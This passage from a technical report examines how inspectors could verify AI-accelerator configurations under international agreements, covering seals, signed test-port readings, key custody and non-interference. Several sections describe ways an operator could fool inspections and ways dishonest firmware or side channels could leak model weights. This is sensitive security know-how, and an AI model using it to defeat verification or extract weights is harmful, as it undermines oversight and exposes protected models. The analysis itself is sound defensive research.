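The random sample is also drawn from the operator's list, so it can't include a chip that is missing from that list. Avellar and Grunewald note that the US agency that enforces export controls has records of cumulative shipments, but not of what each site currently holds. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, although operators in one special licensing programme must keep them and report twice a year.

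*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests moving sampled chips, still in their servers, to a neutral site after the operator removes sensitive parts such as storage. This would keep inspectors out of the data centre and separate the chips from any equipment the operator had hidden around them. Moving the chips would also cut their power, so this approach would suit checking fuses better than checking how the chips were running.

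Inspectors can use seals to detect tampering between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*. On a server, seals could cover the case, the accelerator's mounting and the test connector. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the server since an inspector attached it, but the chip may have been altered before that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* says checks for tampering would probably be easy if the chips were tamper-evident to begin with. The first seals should therefore go on at the factory, or when the operator installs the chips in front of inspectors.

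*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar pattern for whole data centres. Inspectors would work intensively at first, then return at random, at the other side's request, or when the operator changes hardware. Cameras and other sensors would monitor the sites between visits. Repairs would be a continual burden, because accelerators fail often and each replacement breaks a seal. The report lists the cost of having an inspector present for all such work as an open question.

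### A reader that both sides can trust

The auditor wants to be sure that the test-port reader doesn't return stored answers, and the operator wants to be sure that it doesn't copy weights or alter firmware, so neither would want to use a sealed device that the other had built.

Harack and colleagues recommend that rival states either develop verification equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear weapons, or publish the design and pay outsiders who find flaws in it. They don't discuss test-port readers, but a reader would suit this approach because it can be simple. A test port runs slowly enough that a reader could probably use older chips with a single layer and much larger features. People can reliably image such chips, whereas no known method can image all the transistors of an advanced chip without destroying it.

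The reader has to send bits or commands into the port to get any data out, so making it "read-only" would mean restricting what it sends. One option is to store a short set of approved bit sequences in the reader, in which only the random number and the unlock message can vary. Both sides could study those sequences in advance, and the reader could not send any others.

Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of monitoring a data centre's network with two or three independently designed devices and triggering an alarm if their results differ. A test port would allow a similar check, because several recorders can read the same data-out wire. Each side could attach its own recorder and compare a hash of the data it received with the other side's. The auditor could also try the reader on two independently bought chips, one deliberately misconfigured, to check that it reports the difference.

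### Forged and relayed answers

A test-port reader can work perfectly and still receive false data, because plain port readings are unsigned. A small circuit behind the test connector could return bits copied from a compliant chip.

A signature over the reading would stop this, provided that the signing key had never left the genuine chip. The manufacturer would have to add a function that signs the values the port returns. The keyed self-test of Mulhem and colleagues is one model, since the chip combines its response with a secret key before sending anything out.

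A signed answer might still come from the wrong chip. Suppose the operator has altered the accelerator in front of the inspector but keeps a compliant one in the next room. A circuit behind the test connector could pass the random number to the compliant chip and return its signed reply, with a fresh number and a valid signature. Comparing the identity in the certificate with the factory's record wouldn't reveal this if the operator had put the compliant chip's label on the altered one.

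Timing the reply would detect only a distant relay. A signal can travel through about 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back in one millisecond, so if a chip's signing time varies by a millisecond, the inspector can't distinguish the chip in the rack from one in the next building. Physical checks are more useful. The inspector can trace the wires from the connector to the package, disconnect the server from the network and from other accelerators, or test the board on a bench with the auditor's power supply. Removing every channel to the other chip defeats a relay. But hidden radio links are difficult to rule out, and Harack and colleagues warn that smaller electronics make searching for them harder.

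| Remedy | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random number | The operator can't reuse an old signed answer | A live relay to another chip |
| Signature | The answer came from a holder of that chip's key | A copied key, a relay, or a dishonest design |
| Tracing wires and isolating the board | The answer came from the chip under inspection | Hidden radio links; changes inside the package |
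| Seals | Evidence of opening since the last visit | Changes before the first seal |
| Open reader design | The reader sends only agreed commands and records honestly | A chip that returns false values |

Harack and colleagues also describe "liveness pings", random challenges that the hardware must answer every few seconds. Removing a chip to alter it would interrupt the answers. Pings could therefore supplement the seals between visits, as long as the operator hasn't copied the chip's key.

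None of these remedies can show that the chip's design is honest. A manufacturer could build a register that always returns the approved value, and the chip would sign that value correctly. According to Harack and colleagues, even a state with extensive resources probably has no non-destructive way to prove that an advanced chip complies with a rule. Destructively examining a few chips wouldn't prove that the rest comply, because nobody knows how to prove that two chips are identical. Ansari cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples, but its developers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

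### FPGAs that attest their own configuration

Some chips can already check their own configuration in much more depth. An FPGA, whose circuit the buyer sets after manufacture, typically holds a description of that circuit in its configuration memory. *SACHa* (Vliegen, Rabbani and colleagues, 2019) proposed placing a checking circuit on the FPGA that attests the whole chip, including itself. *Run-time Self Attestation of FPGA Based IoT Devices*, by Usama, Aman and Sikdar, describes how such a scheme computes a keyed hash of the data in the configuration memory. A verifier with the intended configuration can calculate the same hash and compare the two. Once the FPGA has passed, it can check the software on a processor, so the system doesn't need a separate tamper-resistant chip.

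Usama and colleagues test the circuit's behaviour instead. The verifier specifies a starting state and a series of inputs, and the FPGA returns the states it passed through, its outputs and the time it took. They tried the method on a Zynq-7000, a chip that combines an FPGA with a processor. The method avoids the overhead of a cryptographic hash, but the verifier has to know how the circuit should behave. It also assumes that an attacker can't change the part of the FPGA that runs the test.

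*TNIC (2025)*, a design for a trusted network card, adds a key that the manufacturer burns into each FPGA. The FPGA's firmware loads a control program, creates a new key pair for it, and uses the burned-in key to sign a measurement of the program together with the new public key. The scheme assumes that the manufacturer, the system's designer and the supplier of the circuit trust one another, which might not be true of rival states.

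These methods don't carry over directly to an accelerator, because its circuit is fixed in silicon at the factory and no configuration memory describes the arithmetic units or the debug logic. Reading back the fuses and firmware shows the circuit's settings but not its design. An FPGA's owner also has the intended configuration to compare with, whereas accelerator manufacturers keep their designs secret.

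The FPGA methods might be more useful for checking the device that reads the test port. If the two sides built that device on an FPGA, each could confirm before an inspection that it contained the agreed circuit. They would still have to trust the FPGA's silicon, which is a concern given the undocumented factory key in the ProASIC3.

### Signed records of what a processor ran

The other precedent uses debug hardware to show what a program did. An attacker who exploits a flaw can make an approved program run its own instructions in the wrong order without changing the program's hash. Control-flow attestation addresses this by recording the path the program took and signing the record.

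Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, in *RAP-Track*, do this with trace circuits on an Arm Cortex-M33, a small processor for embedded devices.

1. Before installation, a tool rearranges the program so that the branches whose outcome could vary are in one region of memory.
2. The verifier sends a random number.
3. Protected software hashes the program, locks it against changes and starts it.
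4. A debug circuit watches the program's position and switches the trace recorder on only in the chosen region.
5. When the program ends, the protected software signs the random number, the hash and the recorded path.
6. The verifier uses its own copy of the program to reconstruct the full path and look for steps that shouldn't be there.

The selective recording matters because a plain trace is too long. In the RAP-Track tests, recording every branch produced logs 1.9 to 217 times as large as those of an existing software method. RAP-Track took between 2% and 62% more processor cycles than plain tracing of the unmodified program, whereas the software method took between 7% and 1,309% more. Most of the programs' logs fitted in the 4-kilobyte trace buffer. When a log doesn't fit, the program has to pause while the processor sends a partial report.

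*LAHEL* (2020) is closer to an inspection through a port because, according to Joia Neto and colleagues, it relies on Arm's external debug features. It records every branch the program takes and counts those it doesn't, so loops fill the log with repeated addresses.

An auditor would like the same evidence about an accelerator's management processors, but it would be harder to get. RAP-Track covers one small processor running one program, with interruptions from other software switched off, whereas an Nvidia GPU has many small cores. The verifier also needs a copy of the program, but Nvidia encrypts its firmware. The trace buffer would also fill quickly. Each entry holds two addresses, so a 4-kilobyte buffer holds about 512 branches if each address takes four bytes. A core that executes a billion instructions per second and records a branch every ten instructions would fill it in about five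 microseconds.

The biggest difference is the attacker. Joia Neto and colleagues trust the trace circuits and exclude physical attacks, but an accelerator's operator owns the chip and can attach equipment to it. A manufacturer could build trace-based attestation into a future accelerator, perhaps for only the short program that reports the chip's configuration, but it would need to protect the signing key and the trace circuits from the operator.

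### How many chips to read

The earlier sampling formula also gives the number of chips inspectors need to read. If an operator has altered a fraction f of the chips, inspectors need to read about ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f) randomly chosen chips to find at least one altered chip with probability p, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% probability, this is roughly 3/f. The table gives rounded figures for a site with 100,000 accelerators.

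| Share altered | Chips altered | Readings needed if every altered chip fails | Readings needed if half of them fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 26,000 | 52,000 |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* includes a guess that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 300 readings would take one inspector nearly four months, and 3,000 would take three years. A team of 30 could complete 3,000 in about five weeks but would need most of a year for 26,000, by which time the operator might have replaced many of the chips.

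The share of chips an operator has to alter depends on what it wants to hide. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so cheating that requires changing each of them is relatively easy to find. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* makes a similar calculation for chips that would save occasional snapshots of the weights they hold. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year.

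All these figures hold only if an altered chip has some chance of failing the reading. If the alteration is in a circuit the port doesn't reach, or if the altered chip returns the approved values, the chip will pass every time and a larger sample won't help. The operator could also restore the approved settings between the notice and the visit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* raises this problem for firmware that an operator updates just before an inspection, and suggests that chips attest to the update earlier. Signed reports at random times between visits would make a last-minute change harder to hide.

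Large samples also produce false alarms. If one compliant chip in 1,000 fails because of a loose connection or an outdated record, 3,000 readings will produce three false alarms on average. The two sides would need to agree beforehand how to handle a failed reading, for example by repeating it with a different reader while the chip stays under seal. Otherwise, an operator could dismiss a real violation as a loose connection.

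### Who should hold the unlock key

Some chips already have the kind of lock that an inspection needs. AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC Technical Reference Manual* (2026), for example, describes a signed unlock. This feature helps an auditor only if the right people hold the signing key and nobody has used the fuses to disable the unlock permanently. An agreement would have to settle both points before operators install the chips.

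| Who can open the port | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer alone | No additional organisation holds a key | The manufacturer, or its government, can block inspections or open ports in secret |
| The auditor alone | Inspections don't depend on the manufacturer | One theft exposes every chip that the key opens |
| The manufacturer and auditor together | Neither can open a port alone | Either can block an inspection, and losing one key ends them all |
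| The holder of a single-use token for one chip | A stolen token is useless on other chips and after its first use | Someone still has to hold the key that signs the tokens |

Joint authorisation greatly reduces the risk that a thief could open the port. Suppose again that each key has a 1% chance per year of being stolen, independently of the others, and that nobody notices the theft and replaces the key. If the manufacturer and the auditor each held a key that worked alone, the chance that a thief could open the port within ten years would be about 18%. If the chip required both keys, it would be about 0.9%. Adding a neutral body and requiring any two of three keys would raise the chance to 2.6%, but inspections could continue if one holder lost its key or refused to cooperate.

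Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for encrypting the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Both parties supply keys, so neither can decrypt the data alone, and neutral parties could hold further keys. If any two of three keys can open a debug port, however, the operator is a poor choice to hold one, because it could join with the manufacturer to open the port without the auditor and change what the chip reports. The operator doesn't need a key to block unwanted inspections, because it controls the building and can refuse entry, though the auditor would probably treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

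Each organisation also has to guard against its own staff. The draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive AI models. A key holder could likewise require two people to approve every unlock message.

Single-use tokens would work alongside joint authorisation. In one possible design, the chip generates a random number when the inspectors connect, and the key holders sign a message containing that number, the chip's identity and a list of the registers the inspectors may read. The chip opens only those registers and discards the number at the next reset. This design would need some extra logic in the part of the chip that controls the lock. The key holders would also need a way to answer requests during the visit, which could be awkward in a data centre with no outside network connection.

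## Keeping model weights out of the auditor's reading

An unlock message can list the registers that inspectors may read, but the list alone doesn't show that those registers reveal nothing about the operator's model. A frontier developer would want that assurance before letting anyone connect a reader. A manufacturer could provide it in at least four ways, each of which would somewhat weaken the auditor's evidence.

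### What the reading may depend on

The reading should depend on the chip's configuration and not on its workload state. If R(c, w) is the reading from a chip with configuration c and workload state w, then for every c and any two workload states w1 and w2:

R(c, w1) = R(c, w2)

The model's weights should have no effect on what the auditor reads, a property computer scientists call non-interference. If an accelerator runs two different models with the same settings, it should give the auditor the same bits both times. If the chip signs a fresh random number each time, the signature will change, but that change must not depend on the model. The model also must not affect how long the chip takes to respond.

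This also rules out readings that would let someone calculate the weights. In one layer of a neural network, each output starts as a sum of the inputs multiplied by weights. Suppose the three weights for one output are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.75. Someone who sets the inputs to 1, 0 and 0 and reads the sum gets the first weight, 0.5. Two similar readings give the other two weights. An attacker who knows the inputs but can't choose them can instead solve a set of equations for the weights. Activations therefore need protection too, just as a cipher's intermediate results need protection from scan attacks.

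A setting can also leak model weights if the software that handles the model can change it. An H100 has 18 NVLink connections. If the driver could switch each one on or off, an intruder who controlled the driver could encode 18 bits of the weights in the link settings before each reading. The chip could prevent this by copying the settings when it starts and reporting the copy, along with one bit that shows whether any setting has changed since.

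A manufacturer could test for leaks by running different models on identically configured chips and comparing the readings. A consistent difference would reveal a leak, but identical readings wouldn't rule out a leak that appears only with unusual data. Tracing every path in the circuit design from workload state to the port would provide stronger evidence.

### A fixed list of readable registers

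The simplest design copies a few settings into a small bank of registers and lets the auditor's port read only that bank. No wire leads to the bank from the arithmetic units, the on-chip memories or the HBM. A debug module with an address filter could provide the same settings, but a fault in the filter might let the auditor read the rest of the chip. A separate bank avoids that risk because the port has no other addresses to reach.

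The bank could hold all six configuration facts that an auditor might ask for, from the chip's identity to its debug state. The manufacturer would have to choose the bank's contents years in advance, because it can't add wires to a finished chip. Scan chains and debug modules often share the test port, so they would have to stay locked while the bank was readable.

Choosing the registers is difficult. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examines how an H100 in confidential mode exchanges messages with the server's driver. The chip encrypts the messages, but according to the accompanying slides, it leaves information about the message queue unencrypted, including the pointers that show where to read and write next. A register that held such a pointer might look like a harmless setting, but its value would change as the model ran.

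### Separation by wiring in WADJET

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) demonstrates on an FPGA how wiring can enforce this kind of separation. Normally, a processor starts an accelerator by writing to its registers. These writes specify where the inputs and weights are, where to put the result, and how large the matrices are. Faulty or hostile software can change any of these settings. WADJET puts a gate between the processor and the accelerator's registers, and the processor has no other route to them.

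1. A separate authority encrypts and authenticates a complete job, which consists of 12 register writes and a sequence number.
2. The processor passes the job to the gate.
3. The gate checks the whole job and confirms that its number is higher than any it has accepted before.
4. The gate writes the 12 values to the accelerator, with the start command last.

The gate's connection to the accelerator has wires for writing but none for reading. Software that took over the processor therefore couldn't use the gate to read the accelerator's registers. El-Hadedy also used an automated prover to show that the gate never issues a read, whatever inputs it receives. To check that the proof could detect mistakes, he put 12 faults into the design one at a time, and the proof failed each time.

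In tests with a 30-layer language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. These tests covered only job approval, so the evidence that no read path exists is the wiring and the proof.

WADJET doesn't keep the model's weights secret. The accelerator's three data ports connect directly to memory, where the processor's software puts the weights, so the software can read them. El-Hadedy excludes side channels, physical attacks and the protection of stored data, and also assumes that untrusted software can't control the gate's key, its reset or the FPGA's configuration. Someone who could load a different configuration could add a read path.

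An auditor would need the reverse arrangement, with wires for reading a bank of settings and none for writing. On an accelerator, the operator couldn't remove this separation by loading a file, because the wiring is fixed in silicon. But the auditor would have to trust that the manufacturer built the circuit it had proved, since a proof like El-Hadedy's covers the design's source code, not the finished circuit.

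### Wiping the chip before access opens

A chip could instead erase its weights, activations and keys, then let the auditor read everything that remains. This protects the model even if the auditor's equipment can't be trusted, and the manufacturer doesn't have to predict which settings an auditor will want. The H100's firmware already erases the GPU's memory and registers when someone changes its confidential mode.

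Overwriting 80 gigabytes of HBM at 3 terabytes per second takes about 27 milliseconds. The disruption to other accelerators is a bigger problem than the wipe time, because wiping one accelerator stops every other accelerator that shares the same model. The chip should also keep the port locked until its hardware confirms that the wipe has finished. Otherwise, a brief electrical fault might cause the chip to skip the wipe and leave the weights readable.

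The auditor then sees the chip only as prepared for inspection, with its fuses intact but its ordinary registers cleared. According to Gu and colleagues, an H100 can store a new confidential-mode setting in a separate memory chip that takes effect at the next reset. An operator could therefore run an accelerator with the mode off for a month, store the "on" setting just before a visit, and let the inspection's reset turn on the required mode.

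The chip could record its settings in a protected register before the wipe, and the auditor could read them afterwards. The auditor would then have to trust that the chip recorded them correctly, much as with a signed attestation. Wiping is therefore most useful for checking permanent settings.

### A processor that answers yes or no

A processor on the chip could read whatever it needed and release only a signed "yes" or "no". The guarantee processor in flexHEG works similarly. Petrie and Aarne compare its automatic checks to a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

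A one-bit answer is safe only if the auditor can't choose the questions freely. If the auditor may ask whether a particular weight is above a chosen value, each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 16 answers reveal a 16-bit weight. Thiergart and colleagues warn of a similar problem in current accelerators, which can't stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations to extract data. The two sides would have to agree on a short list of questions before the inspection and prevent the auditor from adding more.

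Signatures can also carry hidden data. Some methods, including the usual form of ECDSA, use a fresh random number for each signature. Malicious firmware could try different random numbers until the last byte of the signature matched a byte of the model's weights, which would take about 256 tries on average. The signature would still be valid, and an outsider would see nothing unusual.

A manufacturer could prevent this by separating the processor that reads from the one that signs. The H100 already separates some of these roles. Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's patents that only one of its security processors can use the chip's identity key, while a different processor manages the GPU and exchanges messages with the driver. In an audit design, a single wire could carry the answer from the reading processor to the signing processor. Only the reading processor would have access to the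 weights, and it could pass on only one bit per report.

The reading processor doesn't need access to the weights to answer a question about configuration. The manufacturer could connect it only to the bank of settings, which would satisfy the non-interference rule and still hide the individual settings from the auditor.

### Hashes and commitments

An operator may also want to keep some settings private, such as an old firmware version with known flaws. The chip could release a hash of its settings, and the auditor would compare that hash with an approved value.

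As with short self-test results, however, anyone can find a hash's input if there are few enough possibilities to try. An auditor who knows that a firmware component has 50 published versions can hash all 50 to find which one the chip runs. Twenty on-off settings have 1,048,576 combinations, which a laptop can hash in about a second.

A commitment solves this by having the chip hash the settings together with a long random number, say 256 bits, and sign the result. The auditor can't test guesses without the random number. In a dispute, the operator reveals the settings and the random number, and the auditor checks that they produce the same hash. With a separate commitment for each setting, the operator can reveal one and keep the others private. The chip has to compute the commitments from its own registers. A commitment shows only that a value hasn't changed since the commitment was made,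 so a value supplied by the operator could have been false from the start.

The same guessing problem makes it unsafe to hash small pieces of a model. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) gives only 5,106 likely values for a weight in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Anyone with a separate hash of each weight could recover the whole layer.

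A single hash of an entire model can't be reversed this way, but it still breaks the non-interference rule because a different model gives a different hash. The auditor could tell whether the operator had changed models since the last visit, or was running a published model whose weights anyone can download and hash. A commitment with a fresh random number would hide both facts until the operator chose to reveal them.

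### How much a small report can leak

Limiting the size of each report works much better as a safeguard for one chip than for a large site. A chip that sends a 4,096-bit (512-byte) report every hour sends about 4.5 megabytes a year, and 100,000 such chips send about 450 gigabytes. A model with a trillion one-byte weights occupies 1 terabyte, so dishonest firmware could use the reports to send out nearly half the model in a year and all of it in about 27 months. If the chips reported every minute, sending the whole model would take about two weeks.

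The maximum leak, in bytes, is v × r × n / 8, where v is the number of bits in each report that can vary with the workload, r is the number of reports per chip and n is the number of chips. The table applies this to hourly reports.

| Bits that can vary with the workload | Example | One chip in a year | 100,000 chips in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | The whole report | 4.5 MB | 450 GB |
| 256 | A random number that the firmware chooses | 280 KB | 28 GB |
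| 18 | Link settings that the driver can change | 20 KB | 2 GB |
| 1 | A yes-or-no answer about the workload | 1.1 KB | 110 MB |
| 0 | A report that satisfies the non-interference rule | 0 | 0 |

These worst cases assume that someone has altered the firmware so that each chip sends a different part of the model, and that an accomplice collects the reports. Reports from unaltered firmware would reveal far less. The formula excludes any information an attacker could encode in the timing of the reports.

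Even the smaller totals could matter, because developers often adapt a published model by training a small set of additional weights, which may occupy less than 110 megabytes. Training code and notes on methods can be smaller still. An operator therefore can't judge how serious a leak is only by comparing its size with that of the operator's largest model.

Counting only the bits that can vary allows the chip to send long reports safely. The operator knows its own configuration, so it can predict nearly every bit of an honest report. A filter at the edge of the data centre could block any report that differed from the prediction. The operator couldn't forge a report without the chip's signing key. It could use the filter to block an honest one, but the auditor would notice.

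A checking device inside the data centre could also verify all 100,000 reports and send out one 4,096-bit summary per hour, which would reduce the maximum leak to 4.5 megabytes a year. The auditor would have to trust that device. A draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues similarly puts a physical limit on the data rate out of the area that holds the weights, so that a thief can't copy a model quickly even if other protections fail. An audit channel would have to count towards that limit.

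### What power, timing and counter readings reveal

A report without weights can still reveal something about a model if it includes power, temperature or activity counts. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) ran eight published language models on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. They recorded its power use and temperature seven times a second for two minutes, using Nvidia's ordinary monitoring tool without administrator rights. They made 100 recordings of each model, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest.

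The classifier averaged 89% accuracy at identifying which of four families a model belonged to. Within two of the families, it also told the models apart every time by their number of layers or attention heads (parallel units within a layer). The task was easier than identifying an unknown model because the classifier had already seen recordings of all eight models. Four of the eight belonged to one family, so always guessing that family would have been right half the time. When Chaudhuri and colleagues told Nvidia about this, the company replied that customers should disable such readings for sensitive uses, including confidential computing.

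Counters and timing can reveal similar details. *PAGE404* (2026) describes an attack on a GPU that several customers share through separate, supposedly isolated partitions. Hardware counters track memory access and trigger the movement of data, and one customer's activity can delay another's. An attacker could measure these delays to identify the architecture of another customer's language model and infer something about its prompt. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) covers an attack in which delays during a GPU's switches between customers' tasks reveal the types and order of a model's layers.

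Those attackers had to infer activity from delays, but an auditor might be able to read activity counts directly. *NVBleed* (2025) notes that one Nvidia counter gives the total bytes a GPU has received over NVLink, and that earlier studies had found leaks through performance counters. The H100 disables its performance counters in full confidential mode for this reason. A register list for auditors should leave out such counters, along with power and temperature readings, unless the operator has agreed to reveal its activity.

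Recovering weights takes far more detailed measurements. Horvath and colleagues held a probe over the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer, and recorded its electromagnetic radiation 20 billion times a second. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, typically from hundreds of thousands of recordings. They chose the network's inputs to make the attack easier.

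They also measured an RTX 4090, a much larger GPU, from a metre away and through glass while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. The attack targeted three weights and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each one. After 2 million recordings, one correct value ranked first among the 5,106 candidates, and the other two were in the top 12. Metal shielding would block the signal, which Horvath and colleagues say is detectable at this distance but not yet practical to exploit.

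*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) found that extending such attacks to a whole model is much harder. In simulations with noise-free power readings, an attacker needed fewer than ten readings to recover an AES key, but could need more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of even a simple network.

| Target, with noise-free readings | Layers to recover | Readings needed for a working copy |
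|---|---|---|
| Simple image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, an image network | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, an image network | 21 | More than 200,000 |

A working copy in this table matches the original's accuracy but not every weight. Qaiss and colleagues say exact weights are hard to recover because values vary less in the deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare, and because rounding makes different weights produce the same sum. With a realistic amount of noise, an attack using 12.24 million readings of another network recovered only 34% of the first layer's weights exactly, and less than 2% of the second's. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kraken*, so some of this caution comes from people who developed the attacks.

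These results suggest that a power reading once a second might help an auditor identify a model's architecture but would be very unlikely to reveal its weights. They don't show that scan chains or debug modules would be as safe. A debug module can return the values themselves, whereas an attacker with a probe has to infer them from faint physical effects.

### Configuration claims and workload claims

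O'Gara and colleagues distinguish verifying how a cluster is connected from verifying what it does, including how much compute and which data a training run used, and which model the operator deployed. A reading that satisfies the non-interference rule can support claims about configuration but not about the workload.

The rule requires two chips with the same configuration to give the same readings, even if one is performing a permitted training run and the other a forbidden one. No analysis of the readings can therefore tell these chips apart, or tell an idle chip from a busy one with the same configuration. To check which model ran or how much compute it used, an auditor needs at least one bit that depends on the workload.

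That information doesn't have to come out of the accelerator. In WADJET, the authority approves each job in advance and knows its matrix sizes. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes about 2 × M × N × K operations, so the authority could add up the operations in the jobs it approved. The sum would be an upper limit on the operations actually run, because the processor can withhold an approved job.

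However, the authority would learn the number of layers in the model from the job count, and their size from the matrix sizes. One pass of the test model, for example, takes 210 jobs, seven for each of its 30 layers. The authority still couldn't tell which model it was, because the software can put any weights of the right size in memory.

A coarse weekly operation count would reveal less. A chip that performs at most 10^15 operations per second can do about 6 × 10^20 in a week. Reporting its weekly total to the nearest 1% of that maximum would take seven bits. Reports from 100,000 chips would add up to about 4.6 megabytes a year, far too little to contain a frontier model's weights. The reports would still show how busy the chips were, and O'Gara and colleagues list preventing leaks of sensitive information among the open challenges.

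Confirming a model's identity requires much broader access than checking a chip's configuration, because the circuit would need a path to the HBM. It could hash the weights stored there, compare the result with a declared value and release only "yes" or "no". But splitting the same model across eight chips instead of sixteen, or storing its weights in a different number format, changes the hashes. During training, the weights change at every step, so the two sides would also have to agree on when to take the hash.

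A manufacturer could therefore put the configuration check and the workload check on separate circuits, so that a flaw in the workload check wouldn't expose the weights through the test port. An operator could also accept configuration readings before anyone had settled how to verify workloads.
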